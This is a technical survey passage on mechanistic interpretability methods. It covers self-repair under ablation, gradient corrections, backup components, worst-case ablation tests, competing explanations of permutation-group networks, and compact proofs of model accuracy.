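In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested whether self-repair also occurs outside such narrow sets of prompts. They resample-ablated single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. For each head, they examined the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between heads and even between tokens for the same head. On some tokens the compensation was larger than the original effect, so removing the head raised the logit of the correct token. An analyst therefore can't correct ablation results by assuming that the model repairs a fixed share of every effect, such as 70 percent.

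Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where only the final normalisation follows them. Removing a head can shrink the normalisation denominator, which enlarges everything else in the residual stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, the denominator shrank on 91 percent of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation.

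Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. The figure is rough because they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100 percent to keep extreme values from dominating the average. The paper in places also calls it 30 percent of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Much of the remaining repair came from a few MLP neurons, many of which had been suppressing the correct token and did so less after the removal. In Llama-7B, the most important of these neurons made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Different neurons did this on different text, so an analyst can't find them once and hold them fixed everywhere. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of the tokens studied.

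Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that a later one does it if the residual stream still contains the signal that triggers it. As evidence, the backup name movers copy names in some ordinary text without any ablation, and they also began copying names when the researchers gave them the stream that the name movers normally read. However, other components did not seem to compensate for ablating induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token.

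It is unclear how self-repair varies with model size. Rushing and Nanda found it at every model size they tested but did not report a trend. Their results are hard to compare with the 70 percent figure for Chinchilla, which concerns whole layers and factual prompts. Self-repair isn't confined to small models, however, since Kamath and colleagues saw signs of it when they steered attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

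### Compensation inside the softmax

A single head can also compensate for a change to one of its own attention scores. Suppose it attends to three positions with weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 0.98. If an analyst removes the first position's score, the softmax shifts most of that position's weight to the second, and the output is still 0.96. Removing the first two scores together lowers the output to 0.

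*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair and proves that it makes gradients misleadingly small. By the formula from the section on freezing attention, a small change in the first score changes the output by 0.49 × (1 − 0.98) ≈ 0.01 per unit. A method that ranks components by gradients would therefore overlook whatever produced that score.

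The researchers looked for such cases in seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a case when several positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal effects on the output. Every input contained some, and the average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset.

Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), runs the model normally but changes how it computes gradients.

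- **Flatter attention:** it recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even. In the example they become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the gradient for the first score rises from 0.01 to 0.04, leaving aside a constant factor that applies to every score.
- **Frozen normalisation:** it treats the denominators as constants, which removes the repair caused by rescaling.
- **Halved products:** it halves the gradient wherever two quantities computed from the same input multiply each other. If a query is 4x and a key is 5x, their product at x = 3 is 180. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by 3 gives 360, which counts the input twice.

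On Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, GIM's circuits had an average performance ratio of 2.13. The best earlier method with results for every model and task scored 1.56, and ordinary edge attribution patching scored 0.93. But on the circuit-model distance, which also penalises circuits that outperform the full model, GIM was about as good as the best earlier gradient methods. GIM therefore seems better than earlier methods at separating components that promote the answer from those that suppress it, but no better at reproducing the model's whole behaviour.

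The benchmark results are also weak evidence about attention self-repair. Edin and colleagues tested the three changes separately on a different task, which was to identify the input words behind a prediction. On yes/no questions, leaving out the flatter attention changed the score by at most 0.06 across five models, and slightly improved it in two. Leaving out frozen normalisation lowered the score by up to 0.33, and leaving out the halving by up to 0.50.

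GIM also assumes that any upstream change affects all the interacting scores together. If a change affects only one score, the ordinary gradient is the right measure and GIM's gradient is too large.

### Redundancy without repair

Removing a component can leave the answer unchanged even if nothing compensates for it. Suppose a network answers "yes" when the sum of two heads' outputs is positive, and "no" otherwise. Each head writes −0.5 on one input and 1.5 on another, so the answers are "no" and "yes". Removing either head changes neither answer, because the other head's output already has the same sign as the sum.

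Copying either head's output from the second input into the first gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which changes the answer to "yes", so each head seems able to control the decision alone. But setting either head to zero leaves −0.5 on the first input and 1.5 on the second, so neither answer changes. An analyst could mistake this for self-repair, although neither head responds to the other.

Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that backup components can hide the effect of a removal when two or more components are involved. The theory covers ablations that delete a few directions from a component's weights, which removes the corresponding terms from the residual stream. Ablation measures a component's whole contribution on one input, while patching in a value from another input measures the difference between its contributions on the two inputs.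 Either can be larger. When components are redundant, ablation can understate their importance and patching can overstate it.

These results are exact only if removing one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged. In a transformer, removing a head also changes what the MLP in the same layer receives. Khemais measured this interaction for 39 ablations in small transformers trained on an artificial task. The larger the interaction was, the worse the simple theory predicted the result (rank correlation −0.83). The first 14 ablations suggested a clear threshold below which the theory works, but the other 25 did not confirm it.

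### Removing components together

In the first example, removing A and B together shows that the network relies on them, but an analyst first has to know which components to remove together. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and its name movers and their backups total eleven heads.

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, which Khemais cites as evidence that backups distort importance scores, reduces the search by starting from a known set of heads. It measures the effect of ablating each remaining head with and without the known set in place, then ranks the heads by how much their effect grows when the set is removed. In the example, B's effect grows from 0 to 1.8 when A is removed. The paper proves that scores measured one component at a time in the intact network can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

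In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a documented backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for ordinary single ablations. When the researchers first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent. The growth therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. But only 8 of the 141 candidates were documented backups, so even a good ranking mixes them with other heads near the top.

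The evidence from the study's other eight models is weaker. In these models, the researchers used the method to complete circuits of induction heads. The heads it selected worked better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the model's next strongest induction heads in only five. In a separate test on four mechanisms, the average rank correlation between a head's growth and the repair it carried out was only 0.12.

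This method needs two extra runs per candidate, plus two shared ones, on each batch of text. It can miss a backup that becomes active only when other backups have also failed. Wang and colleagues found how much such combinations can matter when they removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model. The two responded similarly when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a step-by-step search for the sets that made them differ most found gaps of up to 3.09 between their logit differences, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. Most of these sets had no obvious interpretation.

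### Holding later components fixed

Instead of removing possible backups, an analyst can hold them at their original outputs while removing the main component. If removing component A has an effect of 2.0 with its backup B held inactive, as in the original run, and an effect of 0.2 with B free to change, then B compensates for 1.8 of the effect. This comparison requires only stored activations and one more run.

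In GPT-2 small, freezing the eight documented backups after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely. When the study froze normalisation during its ablations, the documented backups kept about 80 percent of their growth, so rescaling explains little of it.

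Freezing every later component would hide real indirect effects. For example, the S-inhibition heads in the same circuit work by changing where the name movers attend, so they would seem almost useless if the name movers were frozen. Freezing also gives the wrong answer when a later layer normally cancels part of a component's output. In the earlier example of an attention layer that adds 1.0 and an MLP that subtracts 0.7, freezing the MLP makes the measured effect of removing the attention layer 1.0 instead of 0.3. An analyst should therefore freeze only the components suspected of acting as backups, and also report the result with nothing frozen.

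### Random and worst-case removal

Even removing all the supposedly unused parts together can wrongly suggest that they don't matter. If one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore counts a part as unimportant only if an analyst can remove any amount of it, alone or with other unimportant parts, without changing the output.

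Bushnaq and colleagues build this test into their method of splitting weight matrices into small pieces. For every token, a separate trained network gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1. The method then scales each piece by a factor between its importance and 1, so a piece with an importance of 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. It chooses some factors at random and searches for others that change the output the most.

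Partially removing a main component, A, can reveal its role when a backup, B, would otherwise hide it. If B becomes active only when A outputs nothing, halving A's output lowers performance by 1.0, even though removing A lowers it by only 0.2. But if B always makes up 90 percent of the missing output, halving A's output lowers performance by only 0.1. In that case, a method that looks for the fewest necessary parts might keep B and discard A, even though the intact network uses A.

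Bushnaq and colleagues' 67-million-parameter language model used an average of 205 of its roughly 10,000 active pieces per token. Its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 when they removed random amounts of the unneeded pieces, and to 2.94 when they removed those pieces completely. Worst-case removal raised the loss much more.

| Steps in the search for the worst removal | Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original |
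|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The decomposition therefore passes the random test reasonably well but fails when an analyst searches long enough for disturbances that break it. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness might not be desirable. A long search can combine thousands of tiny disturbances that would never occur together on real text, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the decomposition missed a mechanism. An analyst should report how long the search ran, because the result depends strongly on it.

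The main drawback is the computation needed to train a decomposition for each model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces this by decomposing only what a model needs for chosen inputs and leaving the rest of each matrix in one catch-all piece. On the chosen inputs, training removes worst-case amounts of the catch-all along with the inactive pieces. For style-sheet code in the same 67-million-parameter model, this took about 7 percent as much computation as the full decomposition.

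They also applied the method to a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small, using two lines of Python that import the libraries numpy and pandas. Removing the pieces specific to each line stopped the model from writing the usual abbreviations, "np" and "pd", with almost no effect on other text, and no hidden backup restored them. Swapping the output directions of two pairs of pieces made the model write "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas. This is stronger evidence because training had not optimised for it.

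But Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that the method may lose redundant mechanisms. If some of them are enough to reproduce the output, the others can end up in the catch-all piece, where an analyst would not see them.

### When removal does too much damage

Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Suppose a head always writes a number between 9 and 11, and a later neuron fires only if that number is below 5. On real text, the neuron never fires. Zero-ablating the head sets the number to 0, which activates the neuron. If the neuron then lowers the right answer's logit by 3, the analyst would attribute that drop to the loss of the head's information.

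In spoofing, which Li and Janson measured in GPT-2 small, the value that replaces a component's output contradicts what the remaining components carry, so the model treats the input in a way it never treated any training input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its main experiments with mean ablation to check that its findings didn't depend on using zeros. However, a mean can be just as unnatural. If a head writes only −1 or 1, equally often, its mean is 0, a value it never writes.

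Ablating a head can make later components perform worse, so that the total damage exceeds the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. The extra damage is genuine if those components depend on the head's information, but an artefact if they are reacting to a state that could not occur in the intact model. To limit such artefacts, Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing normalisation, changing only selected paths out of a component, or avoiding zero ablation.

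Self-repair and unnatural activations can also cancel each other out. If a backup component hides 1.8 of a head's effect and a neuron that responds abnormally to the ablation adds 1.8, the measured effect is correct only by accident. To check for this, an analyst can compare later components' activations after the ablation with their range on ordinary text, then freeze any that fall outside that range and see how much of the damage remains.

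## Rival explanations and proofs of accuracy

Even when an ablation measures a component's importance correctly, researchers can disagree about what the component does. For example, two teams gave different explanations of small networks that learn to combine permutations, and each team had ablations to support its explanation.

### Two explanations of one network

A permutation of five items is a way of reordering them, and there are 120 of them. These permutations form a group, which means that any two combine into another permutation and each has an inverse that undoes it. The network receives two permutations, x and y, and has to output xy, meaning y followed by x. Each of its 128 neurons looks up one number for x and another for y, adds them, and sets negative sums to zero. An output matrix turns these activations into a logit for each of the 120 possible answers.

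*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained the network with representation theory, which describes members of a group as matrices. A representation gives each permutation x a matrix ρ(x) such that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). In this explanation, the lookup tables store ρ(x) and ρ(y), and the neurons multiply the two matrices. For every candidate answer z, the output matrix computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z)⁻¹. When z = xy, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. The known algorithm for addition modulo 113 is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

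Their main network used the sign representation, which is 1 for permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number, and the standard representation, which consists of 4-by-4 matrices. Together they accounted for practically all the variance in the lookup tables and 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. Discarding the rest of the logits cut the loss by 70 percent. Removing the standard representation's ρ(xy) from the neurons' activations raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 that results from guessing evenly among 120 answers.

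In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the one-entry sign matrices. They found neurons whose inputs take only a few values, each shared by a whole coset. A subgroup divides the group into blocks of equal size called cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move the card in place 1 to place 5.

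Suppose a neuron tests whether xy moves the card in place 1 to place 5. The shuffle y moves that card to an intermediate place, and x fills place 5 from an intermediate place. The card ends up in place 5 only if these two places are the same. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places, adds the number for x's intermediate place and subtracts the number for y's. The sum is zero if the places match. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, and the output matrix favours the answers that don't move that card to place 5.

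Stander and colleagues supported this with an ablation on 128 networks. Removing every neuron that didn't fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them. However, over 99.2 percent of neurons fit, so the test removed only about one neuron per network. A stricter cut-off, which removed 24 neurons from the median network, is more informative. At least three quarters of the networks still had 100 percent accuracy after it was applied.

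They also argued that the network's units are cosets rather than representations. Output weights had an average correlation of 81.4 percent among neurons tied to the same coset, but −0.2 percent among neurons tied to different but closely related subgroups, which often share a representation.

### Interventions that fit both

Neither set of ablations could show which explanation was right, because both explanations involve nearly the same neurons. Chughtai and colleagues assigned 126 of their network's 128 neurons to the two representations, and the remaining two neurons never fired. Keeping the 126 neurons and removing the rest would support either explanation.

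Stander and colleagues therefore made more specific changes to their networks, and the results matched their predictions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53 (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024). Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so cosets can't explain how these networks work.

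| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations of five | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two lookup tables | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one table | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both tables | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last intervention also lowered the loss in both kinds of network. Stander and colleagues had taken this strange result as evidence for cosets, but Wu and colleagues give a simpler reason. Since ReLU(s) = (s + |s|)/2, and the s/2 parts cancel across neurons, replacing ReLU(s) with |s| roughly doubles the logits. This lowers the loss of any network that is already almost always right.

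### A more complete account

Wu and colleagues identified gaps in both explanations. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't shown how neurons that only add numbers and set negative results to zero could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues hadn't specified which numbers a neuron should assign to the five places, how the output matrix should weight the answers, or what the network's output bias does.

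The new account fills these gaps with a set of vectors that the matrices ρ(x) only rearrange. For the standard representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, b₁ to b₅, one for each place. If x moves the card in place i to place j, then ρ(x)bᵢ = bⱼ. The network needs one neuron for each pair of a starting place i and a final place j, 25 in total. They all assign the same number, a · bₖ, to place k, where a is a single learned vector. For answer z, the neuron for the pair (i, j) has an output weight of −bⱼ · ρ(z)bᵢ. This weight is lowest when z moves the card in place i to place j.

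This shows why the right answer scores highest, provided the five numbers differ. Every answer z involves five of the neurons, one for each starting place and the final place that z gives it. If z = xy, the intermediate places always match, so all five sums are zero and none of these neurons penalises z. If z is wrong, some places don't match, so some of the sums are not zero. The five sums still add up to zero, because each number appears once with a plus and once with a minus. At least one sum must therefore be positive, and the neuron with that sum penalises z.

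Both earlier observations follow from this structure. It also explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than another with matrices of the same size. That other representation needs a set of at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The analyst writes a program, called the verifier, that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can only lower the bound.

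Two verifiers can bound a network's accuracy without any explanation of how it works. One always returns a lower bound of zero, which is true but useless. The other runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a great deal of computation. A good explanation should allow a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, whatever method produced it.

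Gross and colleagues developed the method on transformers that output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K was 4 and the numbers ranged from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs. The models had one attention head, no MLP layer and no normalisation. The head attended more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, and copied what it attended to.

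The logits also depend on terms that this explanation ignores, such as the effect of a number's position on attention. Setting that term to zero changed the average accuracy only from 99.92 to 99.93 percent. This would justify dropping the term in an ordinary ablation study, but in a proof the analyst has to assume that the term takes the most harmful value the weights allow. Causal scrubbing is a similar test that uses sampled values instead of the worst case.

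Because a proof has to assume these worst cases, it can understate the model's accuracy. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 logits and two ignored terms can each reduce the lead by up to 3. The proof has to allow for a total reduction of 6, so it can't count the model's answer as correct, even if the two terms never reach their worst values together.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
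|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Check only pairs of numbers | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, without correcting for shared numbers | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Also use the cheapest bounds for attention scores and the skip connection | 28.3% | 2²¹ |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It works because attention outputs a weighted average, so if the model is right whenever the input contains a single other number besides the largest and the last, it is also right when the input contains several.

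The correction in the table is for terms that depend on the same number. For example, one term might be 0 and another 10 when the shared number is 1, and the values might be reversed when it is 2. The total is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues avoid this underestimate by moving the second term's average for each value of the shared number into the first term. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

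Across 151 models, they also found that a more faithful explanation gave a tighter bound. Some proofs treat attention scores as varying along a single direction. The more that direction dominated a model's scores, the higher its guaranteed accuracy tended to be, even though the proof took the same amount of computation.

### Proofs for the permutation networks

Wu and colleagues' verifier builds an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly. In this network, the right answer leads by the same margin on every input, so one run is enough to find it. The verifier then calculates how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones, and counts an input as correct only if the margin is larger than that difference.

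They applied this to 100 networks, all completely accurate. The coset explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0 percent for every network tested, even for versions trained without the output bias, which it doesn't cover. The new explanation gave an average bound of 50.4 percent, with bounds close to 100 percent for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. It took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

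Inspection showed that the explanation didn't fit 45 of the 100 networks, because either the vector a differed between neurons or neurons were missing for some pairs of places. Among the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent. The failed proofs thus helped identify networks that work differently, although all 100 fit both earlier observations about single neurons.

These results are strong evidence for the new account where the bound is high, because the proof compares the explanation with the network's actual weights. They are much weaker evidence against the coset explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a verifier requires judgement, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions about cosets may have been stricter than necessary. The neurons do follow cosets, but this alone doesn't explain how they combine to give the right answer.

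### The black box in modular addition

Proofs also revealed a gap in the best-known explanation in the field. Nanda and colleagues identified the sines and cosines that enter and leave the MLP in their addition network, but not how its neurons turn the incoming ones into the outgoing ones. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this step for a variant that adds modulo 59 and always gives each number half of the attention.

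With constant attention, the MLP receives averages such as

½ (cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2)

The output needs the angle w(a+b), so the MLP has to double w(a+b)/2. Leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, a neuron with phase φ has the activation ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)], and its output weight for answer c is close to cos(wc + 2φ). The neurons' phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral:

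∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

The integral runs over a full circle. Each neuron supplies one narrow rectangle under the curve, and the total is largest when c is the right answer. Earlier researchers could check this step only by running the network on every input. Yip and colleagues bound its error directly from the weights, using a proof that the curve's slope is at most 2.

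| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error of the approximation | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved upper bound | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The proved bounds are about 11 to 16 times the actual errors. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles are too dense in one region and too sparse in the next, but Yip and colleagues found no way to include this in the proof without a lot of computation. The bounds also cover only the integration, not the accuracy of the whole network. The researchers trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. In these 100, the actual errors were below 10 percent for 82 percent of the frequencies.

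The integral explains only part of the mechanism. The factor cos(w(a−b)/2), which the neurons can't remove, should make the network less confident for some pairs of numbers. But a formula with this factor explained 86 percent of the variance in the logits, while one without it explained 98 percent. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a second, weaker signal in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This signal raises the right answer's logit when the factor is close to zero. An analyst who kept only each neuron's main frequency would have predicted a drop in confidence that mostly doesn't occur.

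### How many explanations fit

The permutation dispute ended with an account that included both earlier observations. In other cases, incompatible explanations can all pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network is small enough to search exhaustively.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. An analyst could label each circuit's neurons with logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average. When they started from just two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to neurons, all of which passed every interchange test. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000.

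These counts probably overstate how much the explanations really disagree, since adding one superfluous connection to a circuit makes it count as a second circuit. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. The problem also occurs in networks with more than six neurons. In one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

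Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. But an auditor who wants to know whether the network uses a particular step needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an explanation without choosing the explanation itself. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, then compare internal activations. The score is 1 if a model resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the other model, and 0 if it always resembles its own variants more.

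They first tested this on networks built to detect permutations with six known algorithms. Pairs of different sorting-based algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm scored 0.01. They also tested models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on prompts like the one about Mary and John. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. If the method is reliable, an analyst could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But the variants are valid only if the analyst has already found the right circuit, so the test depends on the ablations used to find that circuit.

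Those ablations can give the wrong circuit the better score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size from four automatic search methods. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then checked how often it gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. With resampling, the circuit with the better score agreed with the model less often in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the search method.

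Some of these reversals are expected, because matching probabilities and matching answers are different goals, and the check on new prompts also used resampling. But the replacement values also appear to be part of the cause. In a separate test with altered versions of known circuits, zero ablation ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4 percent of pairs on a task that requires a later year, compared with 4.4 percent for resampling. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 selected cases of persistent misranking, 96 of the rankings reversed. Better search methods can't solve this problem, because they would only be better at finding circuits that score well under the ablation.

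### How far proofs have scaled

A proof covers the worst replacement value, so researchers don't have to choose one, but these proofs of accuracy are for very small networks. Gross and colleagues' transformers have one attention layer, and Wu and colleagues' networks have one hidden layer. Somani's computer-checked proofs about circuits cover a model the size of GPT-2 small, but only a version without normalisation.

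The main obstacle is that small errors add up. If 10,000 independent errors each have a size of 1 and a random sign, their sum is typically about 100, but a proof that doesn't use any information about the signs has to allow for 10,000. Gross and colleagues found this problem in a single attention head. Approximating the folded matrix for attention scores caused little error, but when they approximated each of its factors separately, to avoid the computation needed to multiply them, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

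MLP layers add to the difficulty because an analyst can't fold them into one matrix. The integration bound worked because Yip and colleagues found a formula for what the neurons compute, but no such formula is known for most MLP layers in language models. A proof also needs precise definitions of a correct answer and of the inputs the proof covers. These are easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but not for ordinary text.

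Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that assume errors combine in a typical way. Such estimates might scale further, but they would not guarantee anything about a network whose errors happen to reinforce each other.
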